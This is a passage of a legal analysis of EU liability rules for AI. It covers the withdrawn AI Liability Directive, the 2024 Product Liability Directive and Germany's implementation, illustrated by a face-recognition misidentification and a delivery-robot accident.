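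For many victims, proving the fault is the larger problem, and they have to do it before they get any help with causation. This can be expensive, as Ms Smith's claim against the developer of the face recognition software shows. The developer knew that only a quarter of the images used to train the software showed women, but Ms Smith does not know this. She would need a court order to see the data and an expert to examine them, and she would have to pay the expert before she knew whether there was anything to find. The court would presume that the unbalanced data had led to her misidentification only after she had proved the fault in this way.

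For this reason Hacker calls the Commission's approach "half-hearted". Frederico Oliveira da Silva's description of the AILD as an obstacle course for consumers fits Ms Smith's case well, and Wagner titled his article on the proposal "Viel Rauch, wenig Feuer" ("A lot of smoke, little fire"). Hacker proposes that courts presume a breach of duty whenever a system obviously malfunctions, just as the Commission had proposed presuming a defect in product liability cases. That makes sense for claims against developers but is less convincing for claims against operators, because a robot can obviously malfunction even when the company running it did everything right.

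Schwartz is more favourable to the AILD. He would welcome its presumptions for self-driving vehicles, although he thinks the proposal probably did not apply to them. With clear rules, judges would not have to stretch general doctrines of proof to help victims. Since many German scholars want strict liability for autonomous systems, he regards easier proof as a distinctly manufacturer-friendly alternative. But he has reservations about the very broad definition of AI that the AILD borrowed from the draft AI Act. It might have eased proof for victims even when the software was simple and no harder to understand than any other program, which could have discouraged firms from using such software.

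## How were the EU rules meant to fit with national tort law and the AI Act, and what became law?

A national parliament could have passed rules of proof like those in the AILD by itself, since tort law is still largely national. Lohsse and colleagues discussed this point in 2019, comparing national law, European law and an international convention before they turned to who should be liable.

They reject purely national rules because data and smart products cross borders easily. Their example, which they call banal, is the Echo Dot, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant that outsold every other product on Amazon.com in the 2017 Christmas season. They argue that firms would face trade barriers if every country regulated such products differently. A worldwide convention would suit the technology best, but they consider it unrealistic during a race for leadership in AI. China aimed to lead the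 world by 2030, and the United States saw little role for government as a regulator. They therefore favour European rules, at least "for the time being".

The loudspeaker is an odd choice of example, because Amazon sold it very successfully in countries with quite different tort laws. Better evidence came three years later in the Commission's proposal for the AILD. When an accident happens abroad, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so a firm that sells throughout the EU has to deal with 27 liability systems. Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability in their AI strategies, and the Commission expected these plans to increase the differences. An economic study estimated that targeted EU rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7 per cent. But much of that gain would have come from preventing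 national laws that no country had yet passed, so the estimate also depends on a prediction that countries would pass them.

### The intended fit

The three editors of the 2023 University of Münster volume use "holistic approach", "targeted approach" and "coherent approach" as headings in their opening chapter. The Commission had already used "holistic" and "targeted" in the memorandum that introduced the AILD. The account of them below is the Commission's.

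The European Commission called its policy holistic because it combined two directives, one for product liability and one for fault liability. The revised Product Liability Directive would cover only certain types of damage, which mainly individuals suffer. The AI Liability Directive would cover any type of damage that national law recognised, and both individuals and companies could use it.

The AILD was "targeted" in that it dealt with the burden of proof and left the rest of fault liability to the member states. National law would still have defined fault and causation. It would also have determined which losses a victim could claim, how liability was divided among several wrongdoers, how the victim's own carelessness affected the claim, and how long the victim had to sue.

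The AI Act was meant to reduce the number of accidents, and the liability rules were meant to deal with those that still happened. The Commission called safety and liability "two sides of the same coin". In the case of the delivery robot, the AI Act would require the company to follow the instructions for use, and national law would decide whether ignoring them amounted to fault. The AILD would then have helped the pedestrian to link that fault to the robot's failure to stop. It would have created no new duties or claims, but it would have given firms another reason to obey the AI Act, since a breach could have led to a lawsuit as well as a penalty.

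The AILD provided for minimum harmonisation, so a country that already reversed the burden of proof, or held operators strictly liable, could have continued to do so. The PLD, by contrast, provides for full harmonisation, so a member state may not give victims of defective products more or less protection than the directive does, unless the directive allows it.

The AILD would have made claims easier to prove throughout the EU. As a minimum harmonisation measure, it would have left national traditions in place, but this weakened the trade argument for it. A robot manufacturer would still have faced 27 definitions of fault, and stricter rules in some countries than in others.

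### The end of the AILD

On 11 February 2025 the Commission published a work programme that listed the AILD for withdrawal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* also mentions the technology industry's pressure for simpler rules. According to the European Parliament, Poland, which chaired the Council of the member states at the time, had wanted to keep working on the text.

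The Commission approved the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal on 16 July 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The official notice appeared on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the further reason that the AILD would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had justified the same proposal as a way to prevent fragmentation. Minimum harmonisation would indeed have let national differences continue, but they continue without the directive too, and there is now no common minimum. Her objection is a better argument for full harmonisation than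 for having no EU rules on fault.

The PLD had a much easier passage. Wagner (2024) writes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that the EU institutions agreed on it little more than a year after the proposal, whereas the 1985 directive took about a decade. He finds it mysterious that industry gave up old concessions, such as the option to cap a producer's liability, without visible resistance. One explanation he offers is that Europe now imports many of its consumer goods, so the rules largely affect manufacturers elsewhere. It probably also helped that the member states already had shared rules on defective products. The AILD would have affected their general law of fault, an area where the Commission observed that long legal traditions make them reluctant to coordinate reforms.

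Wagner also reports that two Commission departments disagreed before the proposals were made. The justice department, where Staudenmayer worked, and the internal market department differed over whether to create a new liability for operators or update the rules for manufacturers. Wagner doesn't describe either side's arguments or name the officials involved, so we can't tell from his account what Staudenmayer wanted.

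### What the 2024 directive changed

The new PLD, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. In his introduction to the collection by Ebers and colleagues, Danda explains that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. A digital service can count as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service, as when a navigation system needs traffic data. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that develop after the sale, for instance because the system has learned something dangerous, while the product remains under their control. Free open-source software is exempt unless a firm builds it into a commercial product, in which case that firm is liable.

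Victims can now claim for lost or corrupted data as well as for injury and damage to private property. But the directive still does not cover damage to commercial property, discrimination, violations of personality rights or purely financial loss. In Hacker's example, Ms Smith, who lost her home after face recognition software mistook her for a bank robber, would probably get no compensation under it.

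Articles 9 and 10 contain the rules of proof. Under Article 9, a victim with a plausible claim can obtain a court order for relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Unlike the AILD's rule, this rule applies to every kind of product. Danda notes that the directive does not say when disclosure in a lawsuit would end the legal protection of a trade secret. Andreas Spickhoff, who writes about German law in the same collection, suggests that judges might examine sensitive documents in private.

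Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant has not disclosed enough evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if there was an obvious malfunction. It must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. In complex cases where it is excessively difficult for the victim to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume either or both, provided that they are at least likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

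Spickhoff thinks this last rule leaves too much room for interpretation. "Likely" might mean a fair chance or more likely than not, and he considers reading it in the second, stricter sense. Lennart Lutz, who works in the car industry, points out that the manufacturer of a highly complex system may itself struggle to reconstruct an accident, and advises manufacturers to document as much as they can. His objection is reasonable, but someone has to bear the loss when nobody can reconstruct what happened, and the manufacturer at least had the chance to build a system that keeps good records.

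Article 10 also gives the AI Act some of the role in damages claims that it would have had under the AILD. If the manufacturer of an AI system breaks a safety duty in the Act, a court may presume that the system was defective. Martin Ebers warns that this presumption may be of limited use, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems may not be detailed enough for a court to tell whether a manufacturer has met them, and it is not always clear which kinds of harm a duty is meant to prevent. The presumption also applies only to claims against producers and others whom the PLD makes liable, such as importers, so it does not help a victim sue an operator that breaks its duties under the Act.

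Germany left its implementation late. The government's bill for a new Product Liability Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), went before the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, in January. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the Bundestag vote for 8 October. The Bundestag passed the act that week, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release praising the governing coalition's consumer policy. The new rules take effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

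### What the pedestrian can claim now

If the delivery robot came onto the market after 9 December 2026, the new directive applies to it. The 1985 rules still govern older robots, so courts will apply both directives for years.

| | Claim against the manufacturer | Claim against the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National law implementing the 2024 PLD | National fault liability |
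| What the pedestrian must establish | Her injury, a defect and the link between them | Her injury, a breach of duty and the link between them |
| Access to the defendant's records | Court order under EU rules if her claim is plausible | Whatever national procedure allows |
| Help with proof | EU presumptions of defect and causation | National presumptions, if the courts recognise any |
| If the defendant was careful | Still liable for a defect, unless nobody could have discovered it at the time | Not liable |

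If a robot drives into a visible pedestrian, that may well count as an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume a defect. The manufacturer would reply that its instructions allowed the robot to drive only in mapped streets. But the directive also takes account of reasonably foreseeable uses, and a manufacturer could easily foresee that a delivery company in a hurry would take a short cut. The pedestrian could add that the manufacturer should have programmed the robot to refuse. Danda sees a danger that manufacturers will define the purpose of their products narrowly, and courts will have to decide in cases like this one how far doing so limits their liability.

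If the court finds no defect, she has only her claim against the company, and the AILD would have helped her with that claim. Article 9 does not give her access to the company's record of the route, because it covers only evidence held by a defendant in a product liability claim. The manufacturer might happen to have a copy on its servers.

### Can national law fill the gap?

Wagner expects national law to keep filling the gaps in the PLD, as it has since 1985. He calls this a "double-track" system, in which EU product liability and national tort law exist side by side. If the robot damages a shopkeeper's delivery van, for example, the shopkeeper must rely on national law because the van is commercial property. Wagner regrets this because he sees no good reason to treat businesses worse than consumers.

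Staudenmayer has no such regrets about the AILD. Before its withdrawal, he wrote that it was "difficult to make out an urgent case" for the proposal. This fits his principle that liability should follow control, which for digital products usually lies with the manufacturer. In the robot case, however, the delivery company chose the street, so the principle would favour holding it liable as the operator.

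The new PLD may also leave less room for national claims than Wagner assumes, at least against manufacturers. In the collection by Ebers and colleagues, Beate Gsell and Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer examine a clause in the directive that preserves national claims only if they rest on grounds "other than the defectiveness of a product". In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice accepted fault as such a ground. But German courts have made their fault liability very similar to liability for defects. Since a 1968 case about a poultry vaccine, once a victim proves that a defective product caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault.

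Gsell and Mayrhofer fear that the Court might decide that a claim of this kind is too close to the PLD to be allowed alongside it. Spickhoff expects German law to continue as before. The question matters in practice because victims have seldom relied on the EU rules. According to a 2018 Commission evaluation, they invoked contract law in 68 per cent of product liability cases and general tort law in 21 per cent. The pedestrian's claim against the delivery company is not at risk, because it is based on what the company did, not on a defect in the robot.

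In *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, Rimkute argues that EU law will also shape claims outside the PLD, including those against operators. Rimkute starts from Crehan and Manfredi, two competition cases in which the Court of Justice held that people harmed by a breach of EU law must be able to claim compensation, even though the EU had not harmonised the rules on damages. Under the principle of effectiveness, national rules must not make such claims excessively difficult. Rimkute reasons that the same principle should apply when a company harms someone by breaking the AI Act.

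Rimkute next relies on Sanofi Pasteur, a case about a hepatitis B vaccine. Medical research had neither confirmed nor ruled out that the vaccine caused the patient's illness. The Court held that national rules would undermine the 1985 PLD if they excluded circumstantial evidence or required medical research as proof of causation. Rimkute concludes that courts may have to infer fault or causation in difficult AI cases too, and notes that many already know how to do so. When a wheel comes off a moving car, a court can infer that someone was careless. When a party withholds evidence, a court can assume that the evidence was unfavourable. On this view, the AILD would mostly have written down what courts could already do, and the controversy over it was overstated.

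The argument is promising for the pedestrian, because a company that ignores the instructions for a high-risk system breaks the AI Act. But the Court of Justice would have to extend its competition cases to a law that gives victims no claim for damages. Sanofi Pasteur offers only limited support, because it stops courts from excluding circumstantial evidence without requiring them to presume causation, and because it concerned a directive that did give victims a claim. The principle also might not let her get a court order for the company's records before she sues, as Article 3 of the AILD would have.

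Even if Rimkute is right about how the courts will eventually rule, victims and firms will have to wait for the judgments. The Commission warned in 2022 that if judges adapted old rules case by case, businesses would be unable to predict their liability or insure against it. Rimkute accepts that the AILD would have made the law more coherent and certain, particularly for national judges without expertise in EU law.

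National legislators can act sooner, and they are free to make operators strictly liable because the PLD does not govern liability unrelated to a defect. In Germany, the government proposed strict liability for the keepers of e-scooters so that people injured in accidents could claim more easily. According to *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026), the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 9 July 2026. Under a similar law for delivery robots, the pedestrian would not have to search for the missing map, but only in countries that passed such a law.
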